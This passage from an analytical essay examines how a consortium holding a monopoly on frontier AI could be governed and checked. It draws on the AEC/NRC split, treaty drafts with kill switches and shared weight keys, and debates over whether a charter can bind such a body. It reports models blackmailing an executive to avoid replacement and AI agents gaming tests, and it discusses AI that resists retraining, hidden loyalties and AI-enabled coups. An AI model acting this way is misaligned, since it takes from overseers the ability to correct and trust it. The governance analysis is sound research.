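Suppose the creditors would accept anything above 60 cents on the dollar, because that is roughly what they could recover in court, and each country could afford to pay up to 75. Any figure in between is a possible deal. The outcome normally depends on who is more patient and who bluffs better, so each side hides its limit. But the creditors' bankers would ask the same model, and both sides would get about the same estimate, perhaps 70 cents, which would become the obvious place to settle.

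Quick settlements are a benefit, since a country can lose years of growth during slow ones. But the model would have determined how to split the 15 cents that the two sides were bargaining over, and each cent is worth $100 million to each country and $4 billion to all forty. If the specification put slightly more weight on a country's future access to credit, the model's figure might be 71 cents instead of 70, and the debtors would pay $4 billion more without anyone having debated it. Slightly more weight on hospitals might lower the figure.

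Getting the same advice might also strengthen the debtors. In 1984 eleven Latin American governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, to discuss a common approach to their debts, but the creditors went on negotiating with each country separately. Forty ministries that received the same advice could make the same demands without meeting. The consortium could instruct the model not to coordinate borrowers, which would help the creditors, or let it do so, which would help the debtors.

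The other drawback is that governments using the same AI system can make the same errors. Suppose ministries in forty countries each have their own adviser, with an independent 10% chance of misjudging how much debt the country can bear. If all forty switch to one system that is wrong only 5% of the time, but whose mistakes lie in an assumption that affects every country, each ministry is less likely to get bad advice, but all forty will get it at once when the system is wrong.

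| | Forty separate advisers | One better system |
|---|---|---|
| Badly advised ministries, on average | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that ten or more are badly advised at once | about 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that all forty are | practically none | 1 in 20 |

Each ministry does better by switching, so each is likely to switch. The danger is collective, because the IMF can rescue a few countries whose restructuring has failed, but probably not forty in the same year.

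Something similar has happened with human advisers. In 2013 the IMF's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and his colleague Daniel Leigh found that forecasters had underestimated how much budget cuts would shrink economies early in the euro crisis. Growth fell furthest short of forecasts in the countries that planned the deepest cuts. Those forecasters at least worked in different institutions and could argue with one another.

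### Remedies, and the ones a monopoly removes

Governments can use several competing models. Japan's Digital Agency plans to compare foreign and Japanese models this fiscal year, including for bias towards particular values. It then plans to build a platform that can switch models if a supplier fails or withdraws. The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, on the American government's orders, showed why such a platform is worth paying for. The agency is also testing models from five Japanese companies. *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), its March document on the selection of domestic models, calls it important to use models that suit the Japanese language and respect Japan's culture and values.

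Competition between AI models does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Competition does more to expose value judgements, because a ministry whose three models recommend 66, 70 and 73 cents can see that it has a choice to make.

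A monopoly on frontier AI would prevent governments from checking a frontier model's advice against that of a rival developer's equally capable model. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, other companies could still sell models trained with less than 10^27 FLOP, so a ministry could get a second opinion, but only from a weaker model. If the two disagreed, officials would probably assume that the weaker model was wrong.

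Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, reduce a government's dependence on its supplier more than competition does, because the government can run them on its own computers. The developer then cannot withdraw the model or read the ministry's questions, and officials can retrain the model if they dislike its leanings. Japan published part of Gennai's software in April 2026 for anyone to reuse, but the release does not include the models. A monopoly consortium could not publish its frontier weights without ending its monopoly. Governments could keep the open models they already had, but these would fall further behind the consortium's models each year.

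Governments could still legally keep their own experts. Employing ten economists who understand sovereign debt costs very little compared with a bad settlement. A ministry could also have them write down their own recommendation before anybody consults the model, as in Buçinca's experiments. It would be harder to defend their salaries every year when the model's advice is usually better than theirs. The economists would also be useful only if the finance minister sometimes took their advice over the model's, and the minister would have to justify doing that in a way that following the model did not require.

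Governments could also publish the questions they ask AI systems and the advice they receive. A finance ministry could not do this during a negotiation, but it could afterwards, and outside economists could then compare the advice given to forty ministries. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes guidance under which American agencies need not even keep records of AI use for "personal convenience". A monopoly would not prevent publication, and would make it more valuable, because a bias in the only frontier model would affect the policies of every government that used it.

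The consortium could restore some variety by letting each government set the value judgements in its own version of the model. That would return part of the decision about hospitals and bondholders to the ministries, but the board would still decide how far each version could depart from the standard one. The versions would also all make the same mistakes, because they would run on the same weights.

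## The US Atomic Energy Commission and the separation of functions

An AI consortium with a monopoly would build the strongest models, decide who may use them and police everyone else. The standard way to limit such power is to give each job to a different body, so that none can expand without the others' help. The United States tried this with nuclear technology in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power stations and judged whether those stations were safe.

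### Three jobs in one agency

In 1946 Congress gave the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a near-monopoly on atomic technology, mainly to make weapons. The AEC was a national body, unlike the international authority Baruch proposed to the UN that year. In 1954 a second law opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do all three jobs, and that the AEC put weapons and promotion first.

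AEC officials cared about safety, since they knew that a bad accident could destroy the nuclear industry, but they also thought strict rules might destroy it sooner. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts had reservations about its safety, but the commissioners granted the construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the panel to publish its reports. The reactor's core partly melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

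### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had long treated the thick building around a reactor as the final safety barrier, but in 1967 a task force reported that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

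The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho, but it diverted money from the project to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers there ran preliminary tests on a small model with an electrically heated core. The core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result suggested a defect but did not prove one. It came at a bad time for the AEC, whose chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor while utilities were demanding faster licences. The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then decided to issue interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

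The test results came out anyway, and the AEC had to hold public hearings. The hearings took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the AEC's own experts disagreed with one another. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim rules. Walker and Wellock think the safety staff took the tests seriously, and the interim rules would have forced some plants to run at lower power. The rules may well have been adequate, but the AEC had given people a reason to doubt them by hiding the results.

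The AEC had already separated promoting nuclear power from regulating it within the agency. In 1961 it moved its safety staff from the general manager to a director who reported directly to the commissioners. But the same five commissioners still decided how hard to push the breeder reactor and what to tell Congress about reactor cooling.

### What the 1974 split changed

By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry was unhappy too, because the average construction permit took more than 18 months in 1970, up from about a year in 1965. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, presumably to speed up licensing. So the split had support from people who wanted stricter regulation as well as those who wanted faster permits.

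President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety of civilian plants. A development agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and weapons.

Congress had therefore divided three jobs between two bodies, and weapons work stayed with the agency responsible for development. The NRC does not regulate the weapons plants. They have had their own safety board since 1988, but the Department of Energy must only respond to the board's recommendations, not accept them. If governments split up an AI consortium, they would probably be most tempted to exempt security work in the same way.

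### Did the NRC become independent?

Walker and Wellock write that the NRC, unlike the AEC's safety staff, was the "final arbiter" of safety questions. Although they were the NRC's own historians, they give some evidence for this. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a study, begun under the AEC, that had rated reactors as much less risky than fires or dam failures. Two months later a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The NRC then stopped issuing operating licences until the following year and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

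The accident also showed how much the split had left unchanged. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived at the NRC.

A worse case came in 2001, when NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection. The NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years. Its inspector general found that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

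The White House has also put pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. This brings back some of the promotional role that Congress removed in 1974. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners.

Splitting the AEC fixed the problem Congress had targeted, since no government developer can now overrule the safety staff. The split did much less to reduce the regulator's sympathy for the companies it deals with, although the NRC is not simply a captured agency. The split also could not protect the NRC from a president who wants more reactors.

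### A board that can only say stop

Several designs for AI governance would divide power in similar ways. A good test of each is how it would handle an order to deploy the newest model tomorrow, before testing is finished, to stop an attack on the power grid.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought all AGI development into one project, but takes no position on whether it should. She proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts, with the NRC's commissioners as the nearest precedent. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before it trained a model, finished training it, used it internally or gave it access to new systems. Each time, the developers would have to present evidence that the next step was safe.

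Any member of the technical staff, or the president, could briefly halt a training run. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide when to resume. Diplomats and a separate geopolitics division, rather than the board, would handle what the country did during the pause, such as telling China about it and seeking a treaty. The proposal would keep that division apart from the developers because they would have a reason to exaggerate how close rivals were.

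This is the most direct defence against mission creep in any of these designs. Under a similar rule, the European Central Bank could have refused to lend to Irish banks but could not have attached demands about Ireland's budget. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between safety and strategy, because fear of a rival may affect how much risk the board accepts. Stopping a project also has consequences, no matter who manages them.

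Formally, nobody could deploy a model alone, but the president would come closest, since under the NRC precedent he would nominate the board's members and might be able to dismiss those who refused to approve a model. Collusion among staff below the board would be harder to detect. If the developers and the risk-estimation team agreed to understate a danger, the board would approve the model in good faith. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate internal auditors partly to catch this.

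### Two boards that advise

CFG's blueprint for a European "CERN for AI" includes two independent expert boards, one for the organisation's mission and one for scaling and deployment. Both would report to a board of government representatives, which would have the final say. CFG chose politicians for this role because it thinks governments will try to influence AI anyway, and that it is better if they do so openly.

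The deployment board would help write the safety rules and, with the director of security, see that staff followed them. The mission board would draft a plan with preset triggers, so that extra checks apply once AI reaches certain capabilities. CFG expects such changes to come under great pressure, so it wants them agreed beforehand. But the government representatives would approve both the rules and the plan, and presumably could change them.

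If the governments' representatives wanted to deploy a model immediately, the experts could only object, and if management sided with the governments, nobody inside the organization could stop the deployment. The AEC had a similar structure in 1956, when its commissioners heard their expert panel's advice and overruled it. Publishing the experts' advice would help, as Congress decided in 1957, but it would probably be published only after the model was deployed.

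CFG would also weaken the separation between development and deployment as models became more dangerous. It would publish the weights of safe models and license riskier ones to outside firms, but the consortium would run the most dangerous models itself. This makes sense for security, and it means the same organisation would build and operate the models that matter most.

### Off-switches in many hands

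The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would instead have a common body gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few remote sites, develop AI there and monitor how everyone used it. The body could cut off a member that broke the rules. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could also agree to switch off the computers. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb the data centres, which is one reason for building them far from cities.

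The strategy divides only the power to stop computing. The common body would still develop, deploy, monitor and enforce, and its executive could decide quickly. The body could therefore obey the order to defend the power grid by tomorrow, since speeding up defences is one of the few uses the strategy allows. Members could turn the system off later, but only if they knew what it was doing.

In a body of ten, any three members could use the switch, so the executive would need at least eight on its side to be safe from it. The other two would then have only their missiles, if they had any. But any three members could also threaten to turn everything off unless they got more computing power, so making the switch easier to use against abuse also makes it easier to misuse.

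American states once had a similar power almost by accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant, but it could not make state governments cooperate. New York refused to cooperate so that it could block the Shoreham plant, and Massachusetts did the same to block Seabrook. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a plan written by the utility alone, and Seabrook opened in 1990. Shoreham never went into commercial service. A common AI body would have the same motive to bypass members who kept blocking it.

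### Nine shares of one key

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought separates decision-making from development. Private contractors would develop the AI in data centres divided between the United States and the other founding countries. To stop the US government from seizing the project, the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require six founders acting together.

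The proposal does not specify how the encryption would work, but the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979. The founders would encrypt the weights with one secret key and encode that key in a curve that takes six points to determine. Each founder would hold one point. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five together would learn nothing about it.

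This protects the stored file well, but the contractor must have usable weights while it trains the model. If the US government and an American contractor colluded, they could copy the weights during training without asking any other founder for a share. Special chips could keep the weights encrypted until they are used, but the other founders would then have to trust the chipmaker, which would probably be American too.

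The lock also does not match the voting rules. Deploying a model lawfully takes two-thirds of the votes, which the others cannot reach without the United States. But any six founders can unlock a model, so six of the eight smaller founders could do so without American consent and run it in a data centre outside the United States. Washington's remedy would then be to use the kill switch.

MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one could, a country with 2% of the votes could stop the whole project. The switches may also conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out remote shutdown. An order from Ottawa to stop a data centre in Texas would then depend on someone in Texas obeying it. She describes research on chips that work only with a valid licence. If the licences expired every few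 days and several founders had to renew them, anyone who seized a data centre would gain much less, but such chips might take years to develop.

### Deploy it tomorrow

| Design | Approval it would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Evidence of safety and a supermajority of the board | Delay, unless the president removes members who refuse |
| CFG's two boards | Government representatives, after expert advice | Deployment, if the governments are frightened enough |
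| Multi-sovereign deterrence | The common body's executive | Deployment, with a possible shutdown afterwards |
| Draft treaty, new model | Two-thirds of votes and six founders' shares of the key | Deployment, if all nine founders agree (fewer might be enough if shares without votes do not count) |
| Draft treaty, model already in use | Apparently a simple majority | Deployment on American votes alone |

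The last row is the easiest to overlook. Deploying a model counts as a major decision under the draft treaty, but giving a deployed model a new task does not seem to. Most urgent security orders would probably give new tasks to models that are already deployed.

Three of the four designs rely on governments to check one another, and a shared threat weakens that check, as it did at ESA. If all of the governments were attacked, their separate votes and keys would hardly slow them down, even if they did not conspire. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is different because its members would have the job of looking for reasons to wait, rather than just coming from different countries.

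### What separation costs

A regulator may end up repeating what the developer tells it. The risk would be greater under a monopoly, because the only people with experience of the best models would work for the monopolist. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting the board from independent testing groups and giving it the same access to data centres and staff as contractors. She admits that experts are hard to identify, since many machine-learning researchers do not know the basic arguments about catastrophic risk.

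The cooling dispute suggests that a regulator would get some of its best information from the developer's own staff. Scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of the outside critics' doubts, and the hearings made those disagreements public. The NRC now lets employees file a formal dissent, which a three-person panel reviews. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy that system and let a representative argue the case, so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. The developer would then find it harder to hide a bad test, though the regulator would still know less than the developer.

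Having one body both develop and regulate a technology would probably speed up the response to an attack that unfolds over hours, but the AEC's record suggests that it does not save time over years. The AEC's licensing slowed while it still did both jobs, mostly because it had too many applications and too few staff, and its secrecy about reactor cooling then led to a year and a half of hearings. For emergencies, a consortium could keep ready an older model that the regulator had already approved for defending networks. It would be weaker than the newest model, but it could start work within minutes without anyone waiving a test.

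The last objection is that dividing the jobs can leave some of them unassigned. In the 1960s nuclear plants were discharging hot water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC said its legal authority covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. The narrow mandate worked as intended, but it left the hot water without a regulator until Congress changed the law.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of an AI project that uses a model to forecast what other countries will do. The board could test whether the model invents things, but a forecast of war might also help cause one, and neither the board nor the geopolitics division is clearly responsible for that risk. A charter could assign all such questions to one body, but that body's mandate would then grow whenever an unforeseen question arose. Assigning them to the members' council would be safer than assigning them to the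 developer, though the council might meet only a few times a year.

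## Whether a charter can bind an organisation stronger than its members

Dividing an AI consortium's jobs among several bodies protects people only while each body can make the others comply. A ban on military work, or any other limit that governments set before the consortium has much power, also works only while someone can enforce it. Sceptics argue that all of these limits would fail once the consortium had a decisive capability.

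1. Organisations keep to their charters because somebody can make them pay for a breach. Members can withhold money, courts can annul decisions, and banks or suppliers can refuse to go along.
2. A consortium with a decisive capability would no longer need any of these people, and none of them could force it to do anything.
3. From then on, the charter would hold only if whoever controlled the consortium chose to keep it.

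The first step fits much of the record. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for its blacklist after European judges refused to enforce it, and the European Central Bank explained itself to the German authorities when it risked losing the Bundesbank's cooperation. But strong bodies also obey weak ones for reasons other than fear of punishment. Most democracies have an army that could overthrow the government but obeys it. Soldiers obey partly because they think they should, and partly because a coup takes thousands of people and no officer can be sure the rest will follow. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions work in a similar way, because citizens who agree beforehand on what counts as a breach can react to it together.

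A charter can bind an organisation stronger than its members as long as the organisation depends on many people cooperating. An AI consortium might not depend on them, because AI systems could do the work of its soldiers, engineers and clerks. To escape its charter, the consortium would therefore need both superior weapons and a small group in control, with AI that obeys them.

It also matters who controls the AI. Forethought assumes that the governing board would decide how the AI behaves. The members with the most votes would then control the consortium, and the charter would fail to protect the outvoted members and everyone outside. It would fail all the members only if the contractor, or the AI itself, ended up in control.

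### Parchment barriers

James Madison raised this doubt in February 1788, in his newspaper essays defending the proposed US Constitution. He thought experience had shown that it was not enough to mark out the powers of each branch of government and trust to "these parchment barriers". Pennsylvania had a written constitution and a council to check whether officials kept to it, and the council had found that the legislature repeatedly broke it. Madison still wanted written limits, but he also wanted each branch to have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. A monopoly on frontier AI would remove the kind of rival he relied on to enforce those limits.

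Economists call this a problem of credible commitment, meaning that people will believe a promise only if the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave the classic example in 1989. Lenders distrusted English kings, who could stop paying, as Charles II did in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown that it could replace a king, so lenders began to believe the Crown's promises. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later. The government wanted the money for an expensive war with France, but that does not explain why people were willing to lend it.

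Outsiders would have reason to doubt the promises of a consortium on its way to a decisive capability, because they could punish it today but perhaps not in three years. Finke argues that governments would keep treaties nobody can enforce mainly to protect their reputations, and that a good reputation is worth most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it. He considers those gains uncertain.

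The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that this kind of shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants, because the weaker side would rather fight before the gap widens. Forethought similarly worries that outsiders who foresee a world government may steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres, so it wants them to have "credible reassurances" that nobody will violate their sovereignty. If the sceptics are right, a treaty cannot provide these. The consortium would have to leave outsiders with something they could use against it, which would partly defeat the purpose of having a monopoly.

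### How charters stretch in good faith

An organisation can go beyond the text of its charter without breaking it, because international law allows it some powers that the charter never mentions. Lawyers call these implied powers. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out the doctrine and its limits in three advisory opinions.

The first case began in September 1948, when an armed group in Jerusalem killed the UN's mediator, Folke Bernadotte. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible government. The UN Charter did not mention a power to claim on behalf of victims. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), most of the judges found that the UN had this power anyway, "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". They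 reasoned, sensibly, that a UN official who had to rely on his own government for protection would not be independent of it. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, the American judge objected that the UN had only the powers its members had listed and delegated, and that nothing made this one necessary.

The second opinion relaxed the fairly demanding test of "essential". The UN had sent peacekeepers to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, although its Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The Soviet Union, France and others refused to pay. One argument against paying was that only the Security Council could deal with the cost of such operations. The International Court of Justice (1962) found, by nine votes to five, that the General Assembly could divide the cost among the members. The judges presumed that an action was within the UN's powers if it plausibly served one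 of the UN's stated purposes, which they admitted were "broad indeed". They also noted that the founders had rejected proposals to give the Court the last word on the Charter, so "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

According to the digest of opinions in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Australian judge, Percy Spender, warned that majority rule inside the UN might in practice allow it to act beyond its powers. The Soviet judge, Vladimir Koretsky, said that looking only to the UN's purposes would mean accepting that the ends justify the means. The Soviet Union and France kept refusing to pay, and in 1965 the United States stopped trying to strip defaulters of their votes. The legal limit had not held, but the UN still could not make two strong members pay for a mission they opposed. A consortium that earned its own income would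 not depend on its members' payments.

In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health. The Court declined to answer in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) because the question fell outside the WHO's powers. States have general powers, but an international organisation has only those its members gave it for a particular purpose, which the Court called the "principle of speciality". The WHO could prepare for the effects of a nuclear attack, but those effects would be the same whether or not the attack was legal. The judges added that even a properly held majority vote could not give the WHO a power it lacked.

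This is encouraging for anyone who wants a charter to stay narrow, but the case was easy in two ways. The UN already dealt with disarmament, and the Court answered nearly the same question for the General Assembly on the same day, so refusing the WHO left no gap. The judges could also rule only because the WHO had asked them to, and an AI consortium outside the UN might never ask. If the consortium's purpose were as wide as the one in MacAskill's summary, which includes preventing destabilising uses of AI, its lawyers could argue that disabling an outsider's dangerous training run was essential to its duties. I think most courts would find that argument hard to dismiss.

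Drafters could make it harder to argue for expanding the consortium's role by listing its functions, ruling out implied powers and letting any member take a dispute to a court. They should expect disagreement over these terms. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* describes how sharply governments disagreed in the WHO case about how narrowly to read an organisation's mandate. Members who dislike a new activity should also object on the record. In 1996 the judges gave no weight to a single contested resolution as evidence of what members had agreed the WHO's constitution meant. At the European Space Agency, by contrast, no government seems to have objected publicly when the others reinterpreted "peaceful purposes".

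### Would the staff refuse?

In March 1920 a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, seized Berlin with the help of rebel troops and declared himself chancellor. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and he fled after four days. The staff of an AI consortium might also refuse orders or strike if its board told them to break the charter.

Ghiotto (2025) relies on this check in the case of the United States, arguing that soldiers ordered by a president to kill a rival or seize the government would have a duty to disobey, even if the president personally had immunity. But he notes that the check assumes the orders are unlawful. Implied powers weaken that assumption for a consortium, because an engineer told to shut down a foreign data centre would probably have a legal opinion explaining why it was allowed.

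Staff can also use their power against the charter, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they forced the return of a chief executive whom the board had the legal right to dismiss.

The bigger difficulty is that AI may replace the people who would refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an elected leader who wants to be a dictator still needs the army, the police and the civil service, and that their imperfect loyalty protects everyone else. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that in an automated government nobody would be left to refuse or delay such orders. For this check to survive, the consortium must still depend on the work of people from several countries when it approaches a decisive capability, and those people must see enough of the whole operation to recognise a breach.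 The charter would probably have to reserve some jobs for humans, such as approving each new training run, even after AI could do them better.

### An AI that obeys the charter

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather build the refusal into the AI. They use the term "AI henchman" for a system that breaks the law whenever its boss would benefit and get away with it. They compare it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of the consequences he might face. They want AI agents to act as if the law binds them and refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. Human agents already have this duty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review of the idea, quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' explanation that an employer could otherwise profit by having others do the harm.

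A prisoner can sue a warden who forges a doctor's note to deny him medicine, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not legally a person, and in some states he could not sue the state either. Punishing an AI afterwards does not work, so it has to be restrained from the start.

A consortium has the same gap at a larger scale, and its charter could be among the laws that its AI must obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar proposed something similar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a few people could use AI to seize power. They were most worried about AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and a small group having capabilities that nobody else has. A monopoly consortium would have such capabilities by design. Still, requiring its AI to obey the charter answers the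 sceptics better than relying on staff does, because the restraint would cover more of the consortium's work as AI took over more of it.

It is not clear that anyone can build such an AI yet. Today's models can read statutes and reason about them fairly well, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it an open question whether researchers can make an AI treat the law as a duty. It notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without serving its purpose. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments with simulated companies, some models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it much rarer but did not end it.

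A small failure rate can matter a lot when someone keeps asking. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests that would break the charter, and a board makes 100 such requests, each worded differently. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Seizing power would take many successes, so one failure would not be enough. But a board that held the weights could retrain the model until it stopped refusing.

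Laws written for people may not suit AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but not when a much faster or more capable AI does. A charter that allows the consortium to give advice, for example, might have been written with one adviser and one government in mind. The idea of law-following AI is also new. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises what more than forty scholars discussed in August 2025 and does not try to record a consensus.

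Even if the engineering worked, an AI that faithfully obeyed the treaty would protect a minority no better than the voting rule does. Under MacAskill's draft, the same two-thirds vote that sets the constraints on the model specification can also amend the treaty, and the AI would obey the amended version.

The other problem is who interprets the charter. If the AI decided for itself whether a power was implied, it would be doing the job of the International Court of Justice, and could enforce its own rulings. If the board decided, the AI would not restrain the board. And an AI that resisted retraining in order to protect the charter would also resist people trying to fix a dangerous flaw in the AI. A court outside the consortium could settle disputes over meaning, and the AI could treat its rulings as binding.

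This reply would work only if that court existed before the consortium gained a decisive capability, several governments had tested the model actually in use, and no majority of the board could retrain it alone. Splitting the weights among the founders would help prevent such retraining only while the contractor kept no usable copy.

### Terms that expire

MacAskill wrote his draft as an interim treaty. Members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived. Forethought argues that nobody can design a good world government in advance, and that people will do better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Until then it wants fixed voting shares, because a country could otherwise multiply its population with digital citizens or artificial wombs and outvote everyone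 else. It accepts that fixed shares could become very unfair over time.

The deadline comes too late for the case that worries the sceptics, a fast intelligence explosion, in which one side could stop needing an agreement long before the talks began. The draft also does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. Presumably the interim terms would continue, which would suit the members they favoured.

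Finke has thought more about failure, though he is writing about a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI, not about a consortium. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A government could leave sooner because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out particular conditions under which it ends altogether. They mostly cover how an unhappy member may leave.

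Fixed terms are easy to verify, as Finke points out, but the end of a term doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Fixed terms can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Ending a limit on training is also much simpler than ending a monopoly. Once the limit lapses, every developer may build larger models again. A consortium's weights and data centres would still exist after its charter lapsed, but the restrictions on the consortium would not. An expiry clause would therefore have to dispose of these assets, for example by giving every member a copy of the weights on a fixed date.

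Members could not count on general treaty law to let them leave either. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, and without one the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a member leave only in narrow cases, such as a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The drafters would have foreseen the arrival of AGI, since that prospect was their reason for writing the treaty.

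An expiry clause could still be useful if its term began before AGI, at a step that outsiders could check, such as AI doing most of the consortium's own research. The consortium would also have to lose powers if members failed to agree, and the handover would have to happen while members could still compel it.

### Time to react

The sceptics' second step may come true slowly or not at all. If the consortium pulled ahead of everyone else over ten years, other governments would have time to build their own systems, demand access to the weights or threaten to cut off supplies. The charter would then be about as safe as any other treaty between powers that can hurt one another.

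Governments need time, though. The Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions on North Korea. An outsider trying to catch up would first need the chips, and Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for the largest data centres is about a year. A five-year intelligence explosion would leave time for both sanctions and data centre construction, but an eight-month one would leave time for neither.

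Outsiders can prepare to respond faster. The charter could name early signs of trouble, such as an undeclared large training run or a refusal to admit inspectors, so that governments would not have to argue about whether something was wrong. Governments would also need inspectors who did not depend on the consortium for information, and a response they had already agreed on.

The most useful response to a breach of the charter would be to stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. In MacAskill's design, however, several of the countries that could do this are founders, so they would have to act against their own project. Cutting off supplies would also work only while the consortium needed new chips, so the charter should stop it from stockpiling several years' supply.
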